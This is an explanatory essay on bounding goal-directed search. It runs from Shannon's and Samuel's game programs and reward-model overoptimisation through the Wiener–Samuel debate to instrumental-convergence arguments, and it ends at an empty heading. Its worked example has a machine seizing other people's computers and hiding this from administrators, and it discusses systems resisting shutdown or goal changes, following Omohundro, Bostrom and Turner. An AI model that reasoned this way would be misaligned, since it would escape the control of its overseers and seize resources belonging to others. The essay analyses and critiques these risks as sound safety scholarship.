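# Can a machine that searches for ways to reach a goal be safely bounded?

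## What is a goal-directed search, and what would it mean to bound one?

Much of artificial intelligence works by search. A program generates candidate actions, plans or programs and selects among them using a rule or score, called its objective. Chess programs, route planners and the procedures that train language models all work this way. People use search because it can find answers that nobody knew beforehand. For the same reason, a machine searching for ways to reach a stated goal may find one that meets the goal as stated but defeats its makers' purpose, a worry the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960. Bounding such a machine means limiting it so that this either cannot happen or does little damage.

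W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), held in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) that generating candidates is the easy half of the job. A kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube produces endless new combinations, and the skill lies in picking the right one. Ashby also addressed the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Suppose someone needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Both people have picked Green, but the secretary has done far more of the selecting. The designer of a searching machine is like the person who needs a plumber. The designer supplies a criterion but, as Krippendorff points out in *Intelligence Amplification*,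 need not know the full range of alternatives to which the machine will apply it.

### Search on a chessboard

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described the procedure in enough detail to follow by hand. The program lists every move its pieces could make, tries each on a stored copy of the board, and discards any that leaves its own king in check. For each legal move, it lists the opponent's possible replies, which gives the set of positions that could follow one move by each side.

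Next it scores those positions with a weighted sum of features. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn costs half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a position where White is a rook up and a pawn down, with ten more moves available than Black, scores 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

In Shannon's small illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Because Black picks the reply, the program assumes Black will choose the one that is worst for White. White's three moves are then worth +1, −7 and −6, and the program plays the move worth +1. Game theorists call this rule minimax.

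To look further ahead, the program repeats the same procedure, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, three moves by each side give about 10^9, and a whole game of 40 moves gives 10^120. No machine can search from the opening position to checkmate, so the program has to stop somewhere and rely on the score.

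The true objective, however, is to win. A true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The weighted sum is a proxy objective, the measurable substitute that the machine works with. In chess, a single move can raise the score without bringing the player closer to winning. If White captures a queen and the program stops counting there, White is nine points ahead, but Black recaptures on the next move and the nine points are gone. To avoid this, Shannon proposed scoring only quiet positions, where no exchange is in progress.

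Ashby imagined giving a machine a social problem with three conditions to meet: fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income above £500 a year for every family. These conditions are proxies for a good society. Chess has rules that determine who won, but no such rules would show whether the society the machine found was the one people had wanted.

### Training is a search too

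A search can range over scoring formulas as well as moves. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, published a study of a checkers-playing program in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. His program looked ahead much as Shannon's did, but it also searched for better weights in its scoring formula. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. Samuel took three losses as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track, so the program then set Alpha's largest weight to zero. He described the process as a search for the highest point in a many-dimensional "scoring space" with many lesser peaks where the program could get stuck. He reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it.

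Samuel did not let the program change one weight, the one that rewards having more pieces than the opponent. The search works equally well whether this weight rewards gaining pieces or losing them. He noted that if its sign is reversed, the program plays "give-away" checkers and, with learning, gets better and better at giving its pieces away.

Training a modern neural network is a search over its weights, the numbers that determine what it puts out for a given input. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) classify learning algorithms as optimisers because these algorithms search a space of possible weights for ones that do better on some objective. The usual method starts from one setting of the weights and moves in small steps to others that score better, rather than listing candidates one by one as a chess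 program does.

In reinforcement learning, the test is a reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method as learning by interaction, in which a system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the system's policy (its rule for picking actions) so that it collects more reward over time. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the actions are the words it adds.

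Training a language model by reinforcement learning requires a reward, but a computer cannot look up whether an answer was helpful. Lambert (2025) describes the standard three-step solution in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers have added a newer stage in which a program checks the answer and assigns the reward directly.

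That pipeline uses a reward model in place of human judgements, and those judgements in place of what people care about. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, acknowledges that even human preferences can fail to capture this. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states that this kind of training has no true reward function to consult, only a model learned from preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) warns that pushing an imperfect reward model's score too high can make true performance worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target.

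### How hard a search pushes

Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection by the objective moves behaviour away from what it would have been without that selection. The simplest setting in which to measure it is best-of-n, which involves drawing n answers from a language model, scoring each with the reward model and keeping the top one. With n = 1 there is no selection, and raising n increases the pressure without any retraining. The method is crude, but OpenAI found that the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, beat a version trained by reinforcement learning.

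The usual gauge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To calculate it, we find how many times likelier the new procedure has made each answer it gives, then average the logarithms of those factors over the answers. If the procedure keeps drawing until it gets an answer from the top quarter, every answer it can return has become four times likelier, and the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and Ashby's bit is about 0.69 nats.

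Best-of-four is milder than that, since the best of four draws falls outside the top quarter about 32% of the time. The exact value takes a few lines. Rank all possible answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that an ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection has made that answer likelier. The average of its logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under this density log u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

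log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4 this gives 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats, and for n = 64 it gives 3.2 nats. The value grows slowly with n. According to OpenAI's post, an n of around 60,000 is needed for 10 nats, a level its researchers had reached with reinforcement learning.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie, and drawing the same answer twice counts as a tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-four returns the good one 15 times in 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes, because the search can do no more than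 return the good answer every time. In long texts, any particular answer is improbable, so repeats are rare and the formula is close as long as n is not too large.

Because the bound depends only on n, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats all reward models as exerting the same pressure at a given n. This makes comparison convenient, though strictly only the bound is the same. OpenAI's post adds that "not all nats are equal", meaning that best-of-n and reinforcement learning can move a model equally far but increase its reward by different amounts. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the model has become better or worse, so researchers plot the true objective against it whenever they can measure both.

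### Two senses of "hidden"

People often describe a machine's search as hidden from them, and the word covers two different situations.

When programmers write a search themselves, anyone can read its objective and rules, but it may consider too many possibilities for a person to follow. Shannon observed that the designer of a chess program can calculate the move it will choose in any position, given enough time. He also cited an experiment in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 44 positions before deciding on a move. A program looking three moves ahead for each side considers about 10^9 positions. A person checking one position a second would need some 32 years to retrace how it chose a single move.

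In the other, no programmer wrote the search. Training might instead produce a network that generates plans and picks among them by some internal score. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally like this, with an objective that the system explicitly represents, and they stress that good results don't prove a system is one. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the search that led to it took place in its designer's head, not in the cap. A network that plays well might be searching as the designer did, or it might contain no search, and its behaviour alone may not reveal which. Slowing the machine down would help with a written search but not much with this kind, since the objective isn't written in any line of code.

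### Four things to limit

Samuel's checkers program, modest as it was, had limits of four kinds, and later proposals for safety mostly tighten one or another of them.

He limited the goal by fixing the weight on pieces, which defined the task, and letting the program adjust only the other weights. This kind of limit works only if the person who writes it gets it right, as the give-away game shows.

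He limited the program's actions to legal moves on 32 squares, and a search cannot select an option that is not among its candidates.

Samuel also limited the strength of the search. He stopped the look-ahead at 20 moves, counting both sides, because memory ran out there, and he usually allowed about 30 seconds a move. He remarked that too shallow a search results in a bad game, so this limit reduces performance. For language models, the equivalents are a small n or a penalty during training. In the standard form of the penalty, given by Beirami and colleagues, training maximises the reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from the original model.

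The last thing to bound is the time before people can intervene. Samuel's program showed its move on the console and waited for the opponent, and Samuel could manually return the learning process to an earlier state. He wrote that he would do this if it became apparent that something was wrong, which depends on somebody noticing before the damage is done.

A machine need not be tightly bounded by all four measures. Today's chess engines search far beyond any human and settle on a move long before a spectator could check the reasoning. They are hardly limited at all by the last two measures, yet people don't worry about them. The reason is one Shannon gave for choosing chess, which is "sharply defined" both in its allowed operations and in its goal. An engine may sacrifice its queen in a way no spectator understands, but it can only choose among chess moves, the rules decide whether it has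 won, and the worst it can do is lose. Shannon hoped that work on chess would help with other problems, such as routing telephone calls and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. For those problems, somebody has to specify the allowed moves and what counts as winning.

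## Why did Norbert Wiener think such a machine could defeat its maker's purpose?

Before Wiener, Ashby argued that a machine can do more than its maker put into it. Many people in the 1950s believed that no machine could, and if they were right, a machine could hardly defeat its maker's purpose. In 1952 Ashby published a paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. According to the editorial introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of his papers, he was also responding to the Argument from Design, an old argument for the existence of God which assumes that nothing can show more design than its designer gave it. Ashby answered that a designer can build a machine that uses information from its own experience, and that such a machine can eventually show more design than it started with. The extra design comes from the machine's surroundings,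 so its full designer is the person who built it together with the environment that supplied the information.

His 1956 paper explained how this could work by comparing it to the amplification of physical power. A stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because the coal releases far more energy than he spends moving it into the furnace. Medieval engineers, who knew that no system of levers and pulleys gives out more work than a man puts in, might have concluded that no machine could amplify a man's power. Selection can also work in two stages, as with the plumber and the directory, where a small choice sets off a much larger one.

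Ashby's own demonstration was the Homeostat, a machine made of four connected boxes, each with a needle. It comes to rest only when all four needles are stable at the centre. Until then, it keeps changing the settings inside the boxes, using a table of random numbers. Ashby supplied this test and about 300,000 combinations of settings without working out which would steady the needles. The machine found one that did by trying combinations at random.

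Ashby also proved that if a machine of this kind ever settles, it settles on a state that meets the designer's condition. The proof assumes that the signal letting the machine rest appears if and only if the condition holds. In the social problem Ashby posed, unemployment must fall below 100,000. If the official count leaves out people who have given up looking for work, the machine could come to rest on an arrangement that makes people give up. Even with a perfect count, somebody still has to choose the right conditions. Ashby hoped that such machines would rescue a civilisation that people had built "beyond our understanding", but Wiener worried about the conditions they would be given.

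### Wiener's argument

Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his 1948 book *Cybernetics* gave that field its name. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, adapted a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He began with the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. People took this to mean that a machine always remains open to human interference, and so they dismissed warnings about it. Wiener thought they were wrong, and his argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

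1. A machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee.
2. Automating a task takes away the makers' working understanding of many of the steps.
3. The machine can act faster than people can understand and correct what it is doing.
4. The makers have told the machine only part of their purpose.

The machine may therefore follow its makers' instructions and still defeat their purpose, and they may find out too late to stop it.

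Wiener's real example of unforeseen strategies was Samuel's checkers program. He observed that a program with fixed weights seems rigid to its opponents, but that tricks that used to beat a program may stop working if it adjusts its weights from experience. He reported that the checkers program could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, though Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10 hours. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is strong wording for a loss at checkers, since Samuel could no longer predict the program's play well enough to beat it but could still switch it off or return it to an earlier state.

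Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they could build. But this might take them years or generations, and the machine could finish its task before then. Speed and precision would be enough for this to happen, even if the machine were no more intelligent than its makers. He compared the makers to a driver who sees a wall but reacts too late to avoid hitting it.

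Wiener also thought an off switch was not enough, because people act by feedback, watching the results of what they do and making corrections. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up, because they get no signals about the position of their legs. Similarly, someone in charge of a fast machine could have a working switch but no way of telling when to use it.

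Wiener illustrated the problem of an incomplete purpose mostly with stories. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy uses magic to make a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because it doesn't stop. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to report that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener also gave an example from industry. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

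Nuclear war worried Wiener most. He thought armies would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch. A machine cannot learn this from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime anyway. It would have to learn from a war game, in which someone has written the rules for victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but destroys the country.

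Wiener advised that if we use a machine we can't interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This suggests two remedies: keeping the ability to interfere, or getting the purpose right.

### How well the cases support it

Wiener's cases go wrong in different ways, and few of them involve every part of his argument. The apprentice knows that the water is rising but has forgotten the words that stop the broom. The factory owner didn't know that the bottles weren't selling. The speed of the machinery isn't to blame, since he could have stopped production on any day of those six months. The father in *The Monkey's Paw* can't intervene because he learns how his wish came true only after his son is dead.

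The checkers program was the only real machine among them, and it did what its maker wanted. Its strategies were unforeseen, but the rules of checkers fully define winning. Only the war machine, which Wiener was predicting, would combine an unforeseen strategy, great speed and an incomplete purpose. His paper gives reasons to expect this kind of failure but reports no instance of it.

Wiener also argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He imagined a clever Greek slave in Rome who comes to dominate his duller master. As machines improve, he wrote, the machine takeover that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler foresaw comes nearer. But the Greek slave had interests of his own, and Wiener hadn't shown that a machine would have any. His example of the genie in the *Arabian Nights* has the same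 fault. He listed it as a case of literal-minded magic, but the genie acts from malice, having vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. Wiener had already used the genie in a 1949 passage quoted by Vice, where he called every degree of independence given to a machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" and warned that the genie would not willingly go back into the bottle.

### Samuel's reply

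Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that it doesn't work by magic, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

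Samuel wrote the program that served as Wiener's main evidence, and he knew how each of its weights had been set. A rule he wrote adjusted them in response to positions that his rules had the program examine. The program tried to win because he had defined winning for it, and nothing else in the process could have added a purpose.

Samuel also had an answer to the worry that machines would outrun human understanding, reported at length in Burck's (1964) *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?* He expected programs that would modify their own rules, programs that would modify the way they modified them, and machines that would design more powerful machines. But he thought a machine would do none of this until somebody had shown it how, which would require people to understand more than they had before. People would stay in charge because their understanding would have to grow before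 the machine's abilities could. Samuel granted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He put the chance of anyone building one at about the chance that every American would have a coronary on the same night.

If Samuel was right about this, the people who build a machine would always know enough to control it, which would undermine Wiener's second and third premises. But his denial that machines have a will doesn't contradict any of the four premises, since neither the broom nor the bottle factory that bankrupts its owner needs a will to cause harm.

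Suppose a programmer instructs a machine running a factory to maximise output. The instruction implies keeping the line running even when the warehouse is full. Samuel would call this a subsidiary intention, because it is derived from the programmer's intention by the programmer's rules. But the programmer never had it in mind and would have rejected it if asked. The machine has therefore defeated its maker's purpose, even though Samuel's description of where its intentions come from is correct.

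Ashby's way of measuring selection in bits gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be. Choosing one plan out of a billion is a selection of about 30 bits. Suppose one plan in a million passes the maker's test. The test then accounts for about 20 of the 30 bits and leaves 1,000 plans. The remaining 10 bits depend on something the maker never specified, such as the order in which the machine tries the plans. Suppose also that the maker would be happy with only 100 of the 1,000, and that good plans are no more likely than bad ones to come up first. A machine that stops at the first plan to pass will then disappoint its maker nine times in ten, without opposing anyone.

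Asking for less doesn't necessarily help. The bottle factory fails because it has an instruction to produce as much as possible, and a fixed quota would have saved the owner. But the father in *The Monkey's Paw* asked for a fixed and fairly modest sum and received exactly that. (Writers after Wiener, Marvin Minsky among them, considered machines that might seize resources on the way to a harmless goal. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on that either.)

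Samuel came close to conceding Wiener's point about speed. According to Burck, he said the checkers program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Samuel meant this as proof that the machine wasn't superior to man in any general way. But a person who needs years to repeat an analysis can't check it before the machine acts on it, which is what worried Wiener.

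Samuel's claim that a programmer must first show the machine how to proceed is true of the search procedure, which he had to understand in order to write it, but not of what the search finds. He didn't have to know which weights would beat him, just as Ashby didn't have to know which settings would steady the needles. So a maker can understand how a machine searches much better than what it finds. Neural networks have widened this gap, because developers choose the score and the rule for adjusting the weights but then have to study the trained network to learn what it does.

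### What Wiener added in 1964

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener accepted, in one sense, the objection that a programmer has built all of a machine's intelligence into it. But he argued that if Samuel had explicitly foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no difficulty beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him fairly consistently. By Wiener's account, Samuel learned to win again with more instruction and practice, but Burck wrote the same year that the program "now consistently beats him". Wiener and Samuel meant different things by what a programmer had "put in". The defeats show that Samuel didn't foresee the moves, which he had never claimed to do, but the moves could still have come entirely from his rules and the games played.

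Wiener's better point was that a learning program takes on part of its playing style from its opponents, because it adjusts its weights according to the games it plays. Some of its behavior therefore comes from someone other than the programmer. Ashby had made a similar point about the environment.

The book also gives the clearest account of the danger of a servant that follows orders literally. Wiener wrote that magic is dangerous because it grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected the same of machines that learn. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating your own side, unless you have included your side's survival in the definition of victory.

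Some tasks make it easier than others to keep a machine from defeating its maker's purpose. Wiener thought a game-playing machine could take over any task that has a clear and objective test of success. In checkers, for example, even a child can tell who has won. His opposite example was the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn to win such a game, because winning has no meaning in it.

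Translation falls somewhere in between. A good translation gives its readers the same impression that the original gives to people who know the original language, and this is hard to reduce to rules. As a substitute, Wiener suggested having one machine translate an English text into Danish, a second translate the Danish back, and a reader check that the result is recognisably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines with matching errors would pass it. If the first used the Danish word for "Tuesday" wherever the English had "Thursday", and the second reversed the mistake, the final English text would match the original even though the Danish named the wrong day.

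Wiener wanted to keep a person involved as a critic. An expert translator would choose among the machine's alternative versions of each sentence and teach it as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The machine might eventually need much less teaching, but he wanted a trusted linguist to remain in the office. He thought the same applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis, where a machine that worked without a doctor would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". People would also have to repeat their criticism as circumstances changed, because a purpose that suited one period might not suit the next.

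This arrangement lets people compare each stage with what they expected and turn back, which Wiener thought they normally rely on when they pursue a goal themselves. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over when it headed for a tree. Without a way to take over, the designers have to foresee every step.

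Wiener considered one engineering alternative, the failsafe device, which makes a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump about to break down should empty itself of water instead of exploding. He approved of such devices against dangers that people already recognised and understood, but thought them of little use against a danger nobody had noticed. His 1960 paper had already identified a similar weakness in human critics. A critic can reject a bad translation because there is time to read it, but would be much less useful with a machine that acts before the critic can judge it, or one whose work takes years to check.

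### Responsibility, and the machines of the time

Samuel was right that responsibility stays with people because a machine has no will, and Wiener agreed. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he described people who want machines to take over dangerous decisions so they can avoid personal responsibility. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. He predicted that the official who presses the button in an atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way.

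Wiener was more direct in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview dated 24 February 1964. He said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". If people let themselves become less smart than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination by the machine. He thought machines wouldn't declare war unless people created "a setup by which they will". He repeated that anyone who trains a machine on war games should make sure the criterion is what they really want and "not a formalization of what you want". None of this requires a machine with a will, and Samuel could probably have accepted all of it.

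Settling who is responsible doesn't prevent the harm, though. The owner of the bottle factory is entirely responsible for his instruction, but he still goes bankrupt.

Samuel was right about the machines of 1960 as well. The best learning program played checkers, and even at checkers it was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Chess programs played at the level of a fair amateur. There was little to fear from a program that could only propose moves on a board. Wiener's talk of escape from control applied better to the machines he expected than to those that existed.

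By 1981 Samuel thought events had settled the argument. The mathematician P. R. Masani had asked him to comment on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer would contribute so much to human progress. In an accompanying draft, Samuel complained that people who followed Wiener's view were blaming the computer for human failings.

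Samuel praised Wiener's 1952 paper for saying that the machine's dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will. In a version dated a day later, Samuel (1981) added that this conclusion was "still valid". Yet an incomplete instruction is a human shortcoming, and a fast machine that carries it out is a material embodiment of one. Samuel had therefore accepted the view of machines on which Wiener's main argument rests, and they still disagreed about how much damage such a machine could do.

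Samuel's evidence on that question was weaker than he supposed. He himself wrote that computers had been used mainly to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was "still not fully realized". The good record he described came largely from machines that kept files and did calculations for people, who could look at the results before acting on them.

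## Why might a search for a harmless goal choose harmful means?

In most of Wiener's examples, the instruction leaves something out. A second classical argument applies even when the instruction is well worded and the machine understands it. The goal can be one nobody would object to, such as proving a theorem or playing good chess, and the machine may still choose harmful means. Extra computers help with theorems, chess and many other tasks, so a search for a good plan for any of these tasks may produce one that involves taking other people's computers. An aim like this, which a system adopts because it helps with other goals, is called an instrumental goal.

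### Minsky and the choice of methods

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, wrote in an afterword to the 1984 edition of Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* that he expected programmers to stop spelling out procedures. They would instead express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and large programs able to understand intentions would write the software.

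The first of several risks described in Minsky's (1984) *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* is that "it is always dangerous to leave much choice of means to any servants", whether or not we have programmed them. The more methods a servant can choose from, the more accidents are possible, and the master may notice too late to turn back. Minsky also doubted that anybody has pure and unmixed wishes to begin with, though people tell themselves that they know what they want and merely can't put it clearly.

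He kept the term "ultimate risk" for programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought a slight accident of careless design would be enough for such programs to place their goals ahead of ours. He gave the example of the Mailman, the novella's villain, which he described as having motives of its own.

But in Vinge's story, the Mailman grew from a program that a National Security Agency team wrote to protect computer systems, whatever mistakes the operators might make. It then began taking over the whole network. The character who works this out concludes that it was only protecting the network from everyone, including its owners, as its designers had built it to do. It didn't need any new motives for that, because owners who make mistakes are a threat to the system, and shutting them out is one way to protect it.

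In the example most often credited to Minsky, a machine assigned to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. This example isn't in either version of this passage. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Minsky "once suggested" it, while the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed the scenario in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

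Only one of these accounts is first-hand, and it concerns chess rather than the Riemann hypothesis. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalled that in about 1990, when Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee, Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess could have the subgoal of turning the resources of the universe into computers. So Minsky probably did make the argument, but it remains unclear who first reported the Riemann version.

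In the same conversation, Minsky said that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. The infant can take on this enormous project without caring about language for its own sake, so the size of a goal is a poor guide to how much will be done to reach it.

### Docility, paperclips and a chess robot

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had raised the question of control in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He didn't explain how to meet this condition. If Minsky was right about subgoals,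 the machine won't automatically be docile, because people who control it can stop it before it reaches its goal.

The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose a trivial goal to show that a machine needn't hate anybody to do harm. He later added that such a machine would do better without humans, since they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.

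In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed general tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems. He called them "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He began with a robot that plays chess. If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so a plan that prevents the unplugging scores higher than one that allows it. He expected advanced systems to acquire resources and improve themselves for similar reasons, and to protect their goals from alteration. The robot compares plans using its current objective, and it will win fewer games of chess if somebody reprograms it to play checkers.

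### The inference step by step

Suppose that a machine has a year to prove a conjecture, and that it ranks its plans by the probability of ending up with a proof. It has found four plans, with invented figures:

| Plan | Chance of a proof |
| --- | --- |
| Work on its own computer | 30% |
| Rent more computers within its budget | 45% |
| Also take over other people's computers | 60% |
| Take them over and keep the administrators from noticing | 65% |

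The machine picks the last plan. The administrators affect this choice only because they might lower the chance of success from 65% to 60%. The result depends on four conditions, each of them necessary.

This argument applies only to open-ended goals, where more effort or resources would still improve the score. If the machine's own computer were certain to find the proof, the other plans would not improve the score.

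The machine must have a wide range of actions. If it can only write lines of a proof for somebody to read, it has no direct way to take over a computer. (It might still persuade the reader to do something, which is why a narrow output isn't always as narrow as it looks.)

A search can choose harm to people or computers as a means to its goal only if its model of the world includes them. A chess engine represents only the board and pieces. Even if one of its moves could cause a power cut at its opponent's house, the engine could not predict this, so the power cut would give it no reason to choose that move.

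Finally, the machine will choose harmful means only if the objective penalizes side effects too little or not at all. If the objective subtracts 25 percentage points for taking over other people's computers, the last two plans fall to 35% and 40%, and the machine rents computers instead. If it subtracts only 10 points, the last plan still scores highest, at 55%.

The figures also assume that the machine is good at breaking into computers. If the administrators would probably catch it and shut it down, the third and fourth plans might be worth only 10%, and the machine would stay within its budget. It would then be behaving well because it was unlikely to get away with anything else. A more capable machine with the same objective might choose differently, so good behaviour at one level of ability is weaker evidence than it seems of good behaviour at the next.

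### Why a finite task may not end

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a difficulty with fixing the paperclip machine by asking for a set number of paperclips, such as exactly 1,000. A machine that reasons with probabilities may never be completely certain that it has made 1,000.

Suppose a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips counts them and concludes that there is one chance in 1,000 that it has miscounted. Counting again with better equipment reduces this to one in 10,000. The second count raises the probability of success by 0.0009, and a third would raise it by 0.00009. Each further gain is a tenth of the last but still greater than zero. If the machine's only objective is to maximize the probability of success, another check is always better than stopping. The machine might then build better instruments, guard the paperclips against thieves, and keep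 away anyone who might interrupt the count.

A small penalty for effort stops the repeated counting. If the penalty is 0.0005 per check, a second count is worth making but a third isn't. A target of 99% certainty would also stop it, though a machine that ranks all plans above 99% equally might still pick an extravagant one.

Minsky's chess example is also a finite task, since every game ends. But Shannon estimated that chess has 10^120 possibilities, too many for any computer to exhaust, so a machine trying to play perfectly could always use more computing. A machine working on the Riemann hypothesis would gain almost nothing from more computers once its proof had passed a reliable check, but until then it can't predict how many it will need.

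### A theorem about keeping options open

These examples might have been chosen because they end badly. Alexander Turner and colleagues looked for a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and asked how often the best policy leads to states that offer more options.

One example is a machine that can be in a library, in a workshop or switched off. It starts in the library, and at each step it can stay where it is, move between the two rooms or switch itself off, but it can't switch itself back on. Each of the three states gives a fixed reward per step, and the machine follows the plan with the most reward in the long run. It therefore goes to whichever state gives the highest reward and stays there.

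There are six ways to assign three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, to the three states. "Off" has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four. The best plan therefore keeps the machine running in four cases out of six, even though no reward was specifically for staying on. If there were 99 rooms instead of two, the best plan would keep it running in 99% of cases.

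The theorem extends this kind of counting to larger environments. If one side of a choice includes a copy of every option on the other, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour the larger side as the smaller. Shutdown is usually the smaller side, because it leaves only one option while staying on leaves many.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment must have the right symmetry and finitely many states. The machine must follow an optimal policy, which real training rarely produces, and the results about long-run behaviour also require it to weight distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. Above all, "most" refers to shuffled rewards, and designers don't assign rewards by shuffling. Someone who wants a machine to deliver a report and switch off can give "off" the reward of 3, and the machine will then switch off.

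Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). They showed that similar results hold for many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting can redirect the decision-maker from one option to another. But their result is still about how many settings lead to power-seeking, and doesn't show which settings training will find. Turner has warned against using the 2021 paper to forecast what reinforcement learning will produce.

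### Is a superintelligent literalist coherent?

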